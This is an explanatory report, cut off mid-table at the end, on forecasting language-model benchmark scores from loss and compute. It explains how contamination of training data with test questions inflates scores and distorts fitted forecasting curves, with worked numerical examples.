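# Benchmark contamination and the choice of evaluation sets for forecasting AI capabilities

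## What does a capability forecast need from its evaluation set?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a very large body of writing well. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) this takes. Researchers test what the finished model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. For example, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and GSM8K has word problems in school mathematics.

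A capability forecast predicts the score a model will reach on a benchmark, usually before the model exists. The forecaster fits a curve to the scores of existing models and extends it. Developers do this to settle design questions on small models, because a large training run costs too much to repeat. People outside these companies do it to learn when models might become able to, say, carry out software projects or break into computer networks. Each point used to fit the curve is a model's score on an evaluation set, the texts or questions used to test the models, so choosing a different set can change the forecast.

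### Loss and its units

Before a model reads a text, its tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. The model then gives a probability to every token that could come next. If the token that does come next had probability p, the loss on it is −log p: zero for a certain and correct prediction, 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for a quarter. Cross-entropy is the average of this quantity over a text of N tokens:

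loss per token = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

On text that developers kept out of training, this average is the validation loss. Lower is better.

The trouble is that N depends on the tokenizer as well as on the text. Take a passage of 1,000 bytes (a byte is one plain English letter) on which two models each run up a total loss of 1,000 bits. They predict the passage equally well. But if one tokenizer makes 250 tokens of it and the other makes 200, the model with 250 tokens has a loss of 4 bits per token and the model with 200 tokens has 5. Per-token losses therefore cannot rank models that use different tokenizers. The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes, which is the same for everyone:

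bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (loss per token in nats) / ln 2

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports 1,732 tokens for 8,192 bytes of English web text, or about 4.73 bytes per token. At that ratio, a loss of 2.0 nats per token is 0.61 bits per byte. With a tokenizer that averages 4 bytes per token, the same loss would be 0.72 bits per byte.

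Bits per byte is not fully independent of the tokenizer, although handbooks such as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describe it that way. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) examines untrained models, which spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. On English web text, these models get their best bits per byte with a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens, and two released tokenizers with the same vocabulary size (200,000) differ by 0.88 bits per byte before any training. Among 85 versions of one network trained with different tokenizers, bits per byte on a benchmark's own text correlated only weakly with the score, at −0.30 on GSM8K and close to zero on a test of grammar. Those 85 models were all about equally capable, so the result is weak evidence against forecasts that span a thousandfold range of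 compute, but it is a good reason to distrust a small gap in bits per byte between two model families.

### From compute to loss to score

Forecasters care about loss because it falls smoothly as models grow, even at sizes where benchmark scores are still at chance and show no trend to fit. The two-stage forecast therefore uses two curves. The first relates training compute, or model size and quantity of data, to validation loss. The second, the link function, converts that loss into a benchmark score.

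For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law, plus a constant for the loss that no amount of compute removes, to the losses of models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on an internal codebase kept out of the training data. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta also forecast benchmark accuracy, first predicting the loss on the correct answers from compute and then predicting accuracy from that loss. The forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute and slightly underestimated the final model's accuracy.

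The procedure is easiest to follow in the work of Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each size on four quantities of data. For every benchmark they recorded a task loss, the bits per byte of the correct answer given the question. One item of HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, describes a woman trying to wash a dog, and the loss there covers only the words "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again". To these losses they fitted

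L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is now the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the floor. An S-shaped curve then related task loss to accuracy. Finally they put in the size and data of two much larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and compared the predicted accuracy with the measured one. Over eight benchmarks the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. The 16 small models had cost less than 1% of the compute of the two targets.

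Fitting the link is harder when the small models all score near chance. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) reports this problem and addresses it by adding larger published models to the fit. Meta did much the same with its older Llama 2 models. The drawback is that the link then has to hold across models with different training data and sometimes different tokenizers.

### The link function

The link that Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SuperValid*, use is a sigmoid with a floor, and Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, had used an equivalent form before them:

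score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(a(L − b)))

Here L is the validation loss. The floor g is the score expected from random guessing, which is 0.25 on questions with four options. The midpoint b is the loss at which the score is halfway between g and 1. The steepness a sets how quickly the score rises as the loss falls past b. This curve suits a bounded score because it stays near g when the loss is very high, is near 1 when the loss is very low, and changes most in between.

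Suppose g = 0.25, a = 6 and b = 2.0, and no model was trained on the test questions. Three existing models have losses of 2.4, 2.2 and 2.0, and the loss curve predicts a loss of 1.8 for the next model.

| Model | Loss L | a(L − b) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.31 |
| Existing | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.42 |
| Existing | 2.0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Forecast | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.83 |

The forecaster estimates a and b from the losses and scores of existing models. If g is known, this means fitting a straight line, because log((1 − score)/(score − g)) equals a(L − b). The score changes fastest at the midpoint, by a(1 − g)/4 per unit of loss. In this example that is about 11 points for every 0.1 of loss, so small errors in the predicted loss matter. If the new model's loss were 1.85 instead of 1.8, its score would be 0.78 instead of 0.83, even if the fitted relationship between loss and score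 were exactly right.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind this kind of link: that the average loss is enough to predict the score, and that the relation is logistic. The first is more doubtful. Ge and colleagues measured open models' loss on the benchmark text, averaged per character to remove the effect of the tokenizer, and found models with the same loss but different MMLU scores. One mechanism is the way models spread probability over the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and each of three wrong answers about 0.23 picks the right one. Another model that also gives the right answer 0.3 but puts 0.5 on a single wrong answer picks the wrong one, even though its loss on the right answer is the same. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*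 (2024) attributes much of the difficulty of forecasting multiple-choice scores to the probability models place on wrong answers.

Per-token losses are in different units when models use different tokenizers. Sun and colleagues fitted their link across model families using these losses, and they acknowledge that the losses may not be comparable.

### Straight to the score

A one-stage forecast leaves the loss out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted

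−log Q = A / C^α

where C is training compute and Q is the score, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted it to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and tested it on models with up to 6.7 times more. The mean relative error was 1.96%, against 6.35% for a two-stage forecast with a logistic link on the same data. Their explanation is that errors in the loss curve pass through the link and grow on the way.

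Bhagia and colleagues found the reverse. Their one-stage version missed by more than 30 points, while the two-stage version missed by about 4. Differences in setup explain part of the disagreement. Krajewski and colleagues dropped runs that scored within 5 points of chance, held the ratio of data to parameters fixed, and extrapolated a short way. The ladder's largest run used about 2 × 10^21 FLOPs, its two targets used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute, and many of its small models scored close to chance. A direct curve seems to do well once scores are clearly above chance. Before that, the loss carries information that the scores lack.

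Outsiders often know neither a model's loss nor its training compute, so they have to forecast from its release date. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited 62 selected systems up to August 2026 and found no public estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed 2026 release in the sample. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, fitted benchmark scores to release date both directly and through a general measure of ability, such as a model's rating in public head-to-head votes or the main component of its scores on other benchmarks. They call the second method "two-step", though it doesn't use loss. Release date is a crude proxy for the combined effect of better algorithms and more compute. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), release date accounts for about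 half of the variation in the main factor behind benchmark scores. A date-based forecast also relies entirely on benchmark questions, with no validation text to check them against.

### Which text, which models, which benchmarks

A forecast that uses a loss requires a choice of text to measure it on. An independent and identically distributed (IID) validation set is held-out text from the same distribution as the training data, in the simplest case a random slice of the training corpus. An out-of-distribution (OOD) validation set is held-out text from a different distribution. Whether a text is IID or OOD depends on the training run. Held-out pages from a web crawl are IID for a model trained on the rest of that crawl and OOD for a model trained mostly on code. Because companies train on different data, their models have no IID set in common. Even within one company, a change in the mix of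 training data changes which text is IID, so the loss on an IID set can change when the model's skill has not.

Evaluation sets also differ in breadth. A benchmark-level set consists of one benchmark's items, or of text aimed at predicting that benchmark's score. A domain-level set is meant to cover a whole field of skill across several benchmarks. Sun and colleagues built both kinds for mathematics. Their benchmark-level set starts from CollegeMath questions alone. Their domain-level set starts from CollegeMath, the MATH benchmark and questions from China's 2024 university entrance examination, and is meant to predict the average score over the three. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the domain is still limited to what those three benchmarks contain.

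"Out-of-distribution" causes confusion in this literature because authors use it, or the idea behind it, in three senses:

- **Text unlike the training data.** This is the sense in "OOD validation set".
- **Models later or larger than those in the fit.** Pimpale and colleagues test for this when they fit on older models and score the forecast on newer ones. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter targets of Bhagia and colleagues are another case.
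- **Benchmarks that played no part in the fit.** Pimpale and colleagues, for instance, leave out the benchmark they want to predict when they compute the main component of the others.

Success in one sense does not guarantee success in the others. A link fitted on OOD text may fail on next year's models, and a curve that predicts next year's MMLU scores may be useless for a coding benchmark. It is safest to use "OOD" only for text and to spell out the other two senses.

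### Three demands

The evaluation set must be one that neither the models used to fit the forecast nor the model being forecast has trained on, since contamination can raise a score without improving the skill. It also has to measure the skill being forecast, and scores have to relate to that skill in the same way for the next model, which may be larger, trained on other data, or built by someone else.

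Each of these requirements is manageable alone, but they conflict with one another. A benchmark's own questions are the most direct measure of its score, but they are often public, so developers may collect them along with other web text. Freshly written private text is much more likely to be unseen, but someone has to show that it measures the same thing as the benchmark. Text from a whole domain may give a steadier relation across models, though with somewhat less precision about any single benchmark.

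Keeping the evaluation set fixed lets a forecaster compare old and new models, but it gives the questions more years in which to leak. If the forecaster replaces the set, new scores are no longer directly comparable with old ones. Costa compared seven systems on two versions of a test by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. A doubling on the old version corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, so a trend line drawn across the two versions would have bent upwards even if progress had been steady.

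## What counts as contamination, and how much does it raise a score?

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions, or close equivalents, in a model's training data. It includes both a test file copied whole into the training set and a programming exercise that happens to resemble a test question. These cases affect scores differently, so it helps to separate them before estimating the effect.

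A high benchmark score can mislead in two ways. The model may have stored the answers to particular questions, in which case the score is false and the model would do worse on new questions of the same kind. Or the model may have become good at the benchmark's kind of question without improving on other tests of the same skill. The score is then accurate for that kind of question, but a reader who takes it as a measure of general reasoning will overestimate the model.

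### Four grades of exposure

The clearest case of contamination is training data that contains a test question word for word, along with its answer. For example, PIQA, a test of physical common sense, includes a question about how to close a cabinet, and the correct answer is to push the door shut. If a model was trained on text containing both, it may answer from memory. To the extent that it does, its score doesn't measure physical common sense.

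Web pages may also contain a question without its answer. In a public corpus of educational web pages, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, found a question from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, about which material would best insulate an icehouse. The page lists the same four options as the benchmark but doesn't mark one as correct. Training on this text probably does little for accuracy, since nothing in it favours the right option. It can still lower the model's loss on the wording of the question, which matters to a forecaster who measures loss on whole benchmark items. The controlled experiments below all gave models the answers as well, so they don't show how large this effect is.

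A semantic duplicate is a training text that poses the same problem as a test item in different words or another form. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, give an example from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. The test item asks for a function that turns a list of lists into one plain list. The training data of Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, contains a function that does this by calling itself on every inner list, while the benchmark's solution keeps a stack of lists it has yet to open. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, so a more general problem also counts. A semantic duplicate can make the score on its own item false, and it can also mean that the benchmark's overall score measures a narrower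 ability than it appears to.

The last grade is training on the test task, in which developers choose data for a benchmark's kind of task without using its questions. For instance, they might add thousands of four-option exam questions before testing a model on MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, do not regard this as malpractice, though it distorts comparisons between models. The score reflects real ability at that kind of task, but the ability may not extend to other tasks.

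It is not always clear what counts as contamination. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, so any corpus of Python teaching material will contain it, even if nothing in the corpus was copied from MBPP. One could reasonably say that this isn't contamination. But how the text got there matters less to a forecaster than whether the resulting gain extends to the skill they want to predict.

### Copies, model size and the amount of other data

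Researchers have to leak test data deliberately to measure the effect of a leak. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) split a test set at random and added one half, with answers, to the general text used for pretraining, the long first stage of training. They then fine-tuned the model, training it more briefly on selected examples of the task, and compared its scores on the seen and unseen halves. Before fine-tuning, they also checked whether the model gave the leaked answer the highest probability. The two measures can differ because a model may memorize an answer without using it later.

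Bordt and colleagues applied a similar design to language models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. They pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, kept 10,000 of them out of training, and inserted other groups of questions, with their correct answers, at random places in the training text. Each inserted question appeared between 4 and 144 times. Before splitting the questions, they removed near-duplicates, because an inserted question could otherwise give away the answer to a held-out one. For example, the answer to both an ARC-Easy question about a toy boat and an MMLU question is that waves transfer energy.

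They count training data in multiples of the Chinchilla amount, which is about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters. The amount is named after a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The study behind that model concluded that data should grow in step with model size. Most developers now use far more than the Chinchilla amount. OLMo-7B had 17.5 times its amount, and Llama 3 70B had more than 10 times.

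The accuracies below, in per cent, are for models trained on exactly one Chinchilla amount.

| Parameters | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies of the test questions in the training data add 6 points to the smallest model's score and nearly 16 to the scores of the two largest. On held-out questions, a thirteenfold increase in parameters raises the score by 10 points, less than the smallest model gains from 12 copies. Bordt and colleagues estimate that even a single copy could add up to 3 points for the 774-million-parameter model, although one copy of 10,000 questions makes up only about 0.003% of its training tokens.

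Training on more data reduces the gain from contamination. With 12 copies of each question in the training data, the 124-million-parameter model gained 18 points when trained on twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. At 15 times that optimal amount, Bordt and colleagues found no detectable difference between its scores on leaked and held-out questions.

### Forgetting

Further training can erase the effect of contamination because models forget the leaked questions. In a second experiment, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies of the benchmark questions between the first and second Chinchilla amounts of training data in a long run, then continued on clean text. After one more Chinchilla amount, every group of leaked questions still scored above the held-out questions. After five, the advantage had disappeared, even for questions with 144 copies. Complete forgetting required fresh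 text. When they instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the gap in loss between leaked and held-out questions shrank at first but stayed above zero.

They repeated the test on a larger model by inserting four benchmarks, four times each, into the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain was gone, leaving about 2 points each on HellaSwag and PIQA. The 7-billion-parameter model needed about six times as many tokens as a 1-billion-parameter version to forget the same amount, roughly in proportion to its size.

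Part of the mechanism is weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If γ is the learning rate at a step and λ the weight decay, the parameters are multiplied by 1 − γλ before the new update is added. What remains of an early update at the end of training is therefore

remaining share = (1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γₙλ)

over the n steps that follow it. With a constant γ of 0.0003 and λ of 0.1, for instance, about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that models forget faster than this product shrinks, so they use it as a cautious estimate for runs they could not repeat. By that estimate, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. The estimate for Llama rests on an assumed weight decay, and an early update can still influence the later ones after its direct contribution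 has faded.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats this experiment and also reports strong forgetting. Questions with 144 copies still had a statistically significant advantage after training on five times the Chinchilla amount of data, but the researchers suspect that this came from systematic differences between the groups of questions rather than the leak.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that differ only in whether passages were inserted into their training text. The passages included test questions, with up to 256 copies of each. The models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks. The same number of copies had a weaker effect in the models trained on 500 billion. When the passages were inserted only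 in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. Inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them evenly. Bordt and colleagues had found the strongest effect for evenly spread copies, but they placed copies at random and only compared questions whose copies happened to fall early or late on average. The *Hubble* result is more relevant to leaks that all occur near the end of training.

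### Dose and response

One copy of the test data can raise a score in one study while 144 copies have no effect in another. *The Contamination Paradox* (2025) explains both results by the model's capacity to memorize, given by its number of parameters, and what it calls the incentive, meaning how much the training loss falls if the model memorizes the test data. The dose is the share of training tokens that come from the benchmark, and the response is the benchmark score. Model size determines how strongly the score responds to a given dose.

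How much memorizing benchmark text lowers the average training loss depends on the text's share of the training tokens. If that share is d and memorization lowers the loss on the text by Δ, the average loss falls by d × Δ. In the example above, d was 0.003%, so a Δ of 2 nats per token lowers the average loss by 0.00006 nats. If the same single copy were in a run of 15 trillion tokens, both the share and the reduction in loss would be about a thousand times smaller. There would then be much less benefit in devoting parameters to the test set, though a large model has more parameters available.

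The share of tokens isn't the only factor, since the Hubble runs with early and late insertion had the same share but different results. It does suggest that accidental copies on web pages are a modest problem for large models with long pretraining runs. Bordt and colleagues searched 100 billion tokens of web text for their 44,000 questions. Most had no significant overlap, and those with a high overlap usually had fewer than ten matches. This conclusion doesn't extend to fine-tuning, where the datasets are far smaller, so the same number of copies is a larger share of the tokens, and little or no training on other text follows in which the model could forget them. Bordt and colleagues studied only pretraining, and only exact copies.

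### From leaked questions to the whole score

The gains so far are gains on the leaked questions. Usually only part of a benchmark has leaked, and the effect on the whole score is

inflation = share of questions leaked × (accuracy on them with the leak − accuracy on them without it)

If 30% of the questions leak and accuracy on them rises by 16 points, the benchmark score rises by about 5 points. How much accuracy rises depends on which questions leak, because a model gains nothing from seeing a question it would have answered correctly anyway. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated leaks of easy and hard questions with the Hubble model pairs, using the model without leaks to find out what the other would have scored without them. The uncorrected score was often close to the clean score when the leaked questions were easy,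 but it was too high when they were hard, and dropping the leaked questions did not fix this.

Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions without having seen them in training, and 30 of the 40 it can't answer leak. Its score rises from 60% to 90%. If a forecaster removes the leaked questions, the model gets 60 of the remaining 70 right, or 86%. This is still well above 60% because the remaining questions are easier than the full set.

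### A leak that contains only the answer

In the experiments above, a model might learn something from a leaked question besides its answer. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) uses tasks where that is impossible. Each task gives the model a small database query or Python function with one value missing, such as the threshold in a filter that keeps all records above 3, 5, 7 or 9. A private list links a code in the task to the correct value, which the model can't work out from the task itself. A program inserts the model's choice and runs the result to check whether it behaves correctly.

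Singh made 2,048 groups of such tasks, which he calls families, and trained adapters for two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes a model's behaviour while the original parameters stay fixed. For each model and type of task, he trained one adapter on the answers for half of the families and a second on the answers for the other half. Every answer appeared in two formats, 32 times each. For each family, he then compared the adapter trained on its answer with the one that wasn't. This comparison controls for the difficulty of the task and any general effect of fine-tuning.

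Without exposure, accuracy was 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. Exposure raised Mistral's accuracy by 3.2 points on database queries and 7.2 on Python, and Gemma's by 10.7 points on database queries and 4.3 on Python. Rewording the tasks hardly changed the gains, which ranged from 3.2 to 10.3 points. Renaming the tables or data fields, and regenerating the test data for queries, still left gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points.

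All of these gains are false in the sense used here, because there was no skill to acquire. Their sizes are less informative, because Singh set the sampling temperature and adapter scaling separately for each combination and trained only one adapter for each half. He also notes that the experiment measures the effect of a controlled amount of contamination in fine-tuning, not the average effect of leaks on the web.

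### Shallow generalization

Spiesberger and colleagues asked whether training on some of a benchmark's items also raises scores on the others. They first looked for semantic duplicates of test items in all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and in 1% of its pretraining data. A program retrieved the texts closest in meaning to each item, and a language model judged which were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, was in the data word for word, an error the Olmo team has since fixed. They found no duplicates for MuSR, which tests reasoning over longer stories.

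They then split three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half, with worked answers written by Claude Opus 4.5. They tested the model on the original questions from both halves and, as a control, on a different benchmark from a related domain. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The semantic-duplicate results come from training on newly generated stories for MuSR, paraphrases for ZebraLogic and Python exercises for MBPP.

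| Benchmark and control | Fine-tuned on | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR; TrueDetective | nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | semantic duplicates | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic; ARC-Challenge | nothing | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | semantic duplicates | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP; HumanEval | nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
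| | exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Training Olmo 3 on half of the MuSR questions raised its score on the other half by about 20 points, roughly as much as on the half it trained on, and didn't improve the control score. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the gain extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Fine-tuning on the closest non-duplicate texts barely changed MuSR scores, so similarity of topic doesn't explain the gain. The worked answers probably matter, because a better teacher model produced larger gains. Olmo 3 may have learned mainly how to approach MuSR stories.

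The controls are the weak point. Olmo 3 scores 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%, so the test might well miss a real improvement in reasoning. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, so it is not an obvious control for logic puzzles. The ZebraLogic result has a further problem, because the model's earlier training included many of the "unseen" puzzles.

A second experiment used a contamination rate closer to that of real training data. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 examples are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP item. They applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples with duplicates, four for each of 125 seen questions. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen questions than the same models fine-tuned on clean data.

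This is evidence that a realistic dose of contamination can matter, though it is debatable how realistic this dose was. The experiment took its duplication rate from elementary Python exercises, which are widely repeated, and applied it to a benchmark for which the researchers found no natural duplicates. The duplicates made up 5% of the data, and over ten passes the model trained on duplicates of each seen question 40 times. Olmo 3 showed no difference on unseen questions after five passes, and more than half of the later gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse. The two Qwen models showed clearer gains, which were already significant after five passes.

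### Why rewording removes the gain in some studies

The gains Singh found persisted after rewording, and the gains on MuSR effectively did too. But in the Hubble models, exposure to paraphrased MMLU questions did not help with the originals. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, that small models that had memorized competition mathematics failed once the problems were reworded.

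| Study | Parameters | Stage of exposure | Change between training and test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | up to 344 million | pretraining | problems reworded or given new numbers | gone |
| Wei and colleagues, *Hubble* | 1 and 8 billion | pretraining | MMLU questions paraphrased | none |
| Singh | 7 and 31 billion | fine-tuning | tasks reworded or fields renamed | mostly kept |
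| Spiesberger and colleagues | 7 to 9 billion | fine-tuning | new MuSR stories | kept |

Model size explains part of the difference in how much contamination helps when questions are reworded. A model that can't do competition mathematics at all has no other way to solve a problem when the wording it memorized changes. Bordt and colleagues left reworded questions out of their study because they expected their small models to make less use of related text than large ones do. They cite a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 that gained more than 20 points from rephrased questions. But size can't explain the whole difference, since the larger Hubble model is about as big as Olmo 3.

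The studies divide more cleanly by when the model saw the questions. In the first two, it saw them during pretraining, scattered among billions of tokens of other text, while it was still learning basic skills. In the last two, an already trained model saw them in concentrated form at the end. Such a model can already recognize that two differently worded questions are equivalent, so it can apply what it learns from one to the other.

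The effect also depends on the kind of task. Singh's rewordings keep the code that identifies the right answer, so the model only has to recall a link between a code and a value. MuSR stories share a structure, so a method that works on one works on the next. MMLU questions mostly depend on separate facts, so learning one helps little with another. In WinoGrande, an extreme case, the model must decide which of two things a sentence refers to, and many items come in pairs where a small change in wording reverses the answer. The Hubble models did worse on the partners of leaked items, and on leaked items in a new format, than on unseen items, apparently because they had tied the answer to the wording.

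The invented biographies in the Hubble data support the same conclusion. Wei and colleagues inserted many paraphrases of each biography, and the models could answer new queries about the people in them. With many copies, the 8-billion-parameter model did better on these queries when trained on paraphrases than on identical copies. So rewording in pretraining can help a model retain a simple fact, although it didn't help with exam questions. No study here varies model size, training stage and task one at a time, so we can only guess how much each contributes.

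### Unseen questions from a contaminated benchmark

The usual way to detect inflation is to compare a model's accuracy on leaked questions with its accuracy on questions that didn't leak. This works when the leak doesn't also raise accuracy on the other questions. Bordt and colleagues checked this by comparing a heavily contaminated model with a clean one on the held-out questions. The models scored 42.2% and 41.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. The method would have failed on MuSR. After fine-tuning on exact copies, accuracy rose by more than 20 points on both the seen and unseen halves, which ended up less than 1 point apart, so someone with only the finished model would have concluded that the leak hadn't inflated the score.

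Scores on unseen questions from a contaminated benchmark may therefore still overstate the wider skill. Wei, Li and colleagues, in their work on correction, treat such spillover as part of generalization and don't try to remove it. This is reasonable for estimating what the model would score on the benchmark's questions if it hadn't seen them. But the 20 points are misleading for someone who uses MuSR to forecast reasoning in general. They will also distort a forecast of the next model's MuSR score if that model's developer doesn't train on similar stories.

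Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control benchmark from the same domain alongside every target benchmark, chosen so that the model scores well above chance on the control. They acknowledge that weak generalization may matter little in practice if developers can bring every common task into the training data. But they want scores obtained this way to be labelled as such, and they doubt that even perfect interpolation between known tasks is equivalent to handling new ones. Weak generalization matters to forecasters in particular because the tasks on which they most want to predict performance often have little training data yet.

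MBPP is the exception to the pattern. Semantic duplicates of its exercises raised the score on the unseen half by 7 points and also raised HumanEval, another benchmark of short Python functions, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Exact copies raised neither score significantly. The unseen half rose by 2 points and HumanEval fell by 6. The HumanEval rise from semantic duplicates is a little over two standard errors, so it could be partly luck. But we would also expect a rise if the varied exercises taught the model basic Python, in which case part of its higher MBPP score reflects real skill.

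## How does contamination change a fitted curve and the forecast read from it?

A link function maps a model's validation loss to its benchmark score, and contamination can distort either number. Memorising some of the benchmark's questions makes a model's score too high for its loss, while training on the text used to measure loss makes its loss too low for its score. The size of the forecast error depends more on whether the amount of memorisation varies between models than on how much they have memorised.

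### Scores that are too high

The example in the first section had three models with losses of 2.4, 2.2 and 2.0, and a link with g = 0.25, a = 6 and b = 2.0. Suppose these models have memorised 0%, 5% and 15% of the items they would otherwise fail. If s is a model's clean score and m is the share of its would-be failures that it has memorised, then

measured score = s + m(1 − s)

The best model would fail 37.5% of the items. Memorising 15% of those adds 5.6 points to its score.

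To refit the curve, the forecaster converts each score to z = log((1 − score)/(score − g)), which equals a(L − b), and fits a line to the three points by least squares.

| Loss L | Clean score | Memorised share of failures | Measured score | Clean z | Measured z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.312 | 0% | 0.312 | 2.400 | 2.400 |
| 2.2 | 0.424 | 5% | 0.452 | 1.200 | 0.995 |
| 2.0 | 0.625 | 15% | 0.681 | 0 | −0.302 |

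With three evenly spaced losses, the slope is the difference between the outer two values of z divided by the difference between their losses, or (2.400 + 0.302)/0.4 = 6.76. The line passes through the average point, where L = 2.2 and z = 1.031, so it crosses zero at b = 2.2 − 1.031/6.76 = 2.05. At a loss of 1.8, z = 1.031 − 6.76 × 0.4 = −1.67, and the forecast is 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(−1.67)) = 0.88, compared with the clean value of 0.83.

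The next model could still score 0.88, but only if it had memorised about 32% of the items it would otherwise fail. If it had memorised 15% of them, as the best existing model did, it would score 0.85. So if each new model has memorised a larger share than the last, a backtest can make this forecast look accurate even though it overstates the model's skill by more than 5 points.

### Losses that are too low

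Now suppose no model has memorised any answers, but the largest one has trained on the validation text. Its measured loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9 and its score stays at 0.625. The three points (L, z) are now (2.4, 2.4), (2.2, 1.2) and (1.9, 0), with an average loss of 2.167 and an average z of 1.2. The steps are

a = Σ(L − 2.167)(z − 1.2) / Σ(L − 2.167)² = 0.600/0.127 = 4.74

b = 2.167 − 1.2/4.74 = 1.91

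z at a loss of 1.8 = 4.74 × (1.8 − 1.91) ≈ −0.54

which gives a forecast of 0.72, about 10 points too low. The largest model seems to have gained little from its low loss, so the refitted curve is flatter and predicts less from the next reduction in loss.

This assumes that the next model's loss of 1.8 is clean. If the forecaster also extrapolates the loss from the contaminated values, the two errors can largely cancel. Suppose each model used the same multiple of the previous one's compute, and loss changes linearly from one model to the next. A line fitted to losses of 2.4, 2.2 and 1.9 predicts 1.67 for the next model, and the refitted link converts that to a score of 0.82. The score forecast is nearly right, but the loss forecast is too low, so a clean run that reached 1.8 would look like a failure.

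### Equal and unequal shifts

An equal leak does less damage. If every model has memorised the same share m of its would-be failures, the measured scores still follow a sigmoid with the same a and b. Only the floor moves:

new floor = g + m(1 − g)

With m at 15% in all three models, the floor rises from 0.25 to 0.36. If the forecaster refits the floor, the forecast is 0.85, which is correct for a next model with the same leak and less than 3 points above the clean value. If the forecaster fixes the floor at the guessing rate, the shift changes the fitted slope and midpoint instead. The slope drops to 3.91 and the forecast to 0.80. Both errors are about half the size of the error from the growing leak, even though the average memorised share is more than twice as large.

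| Contamination | g | a | b | Forecast at loss 1.8 |
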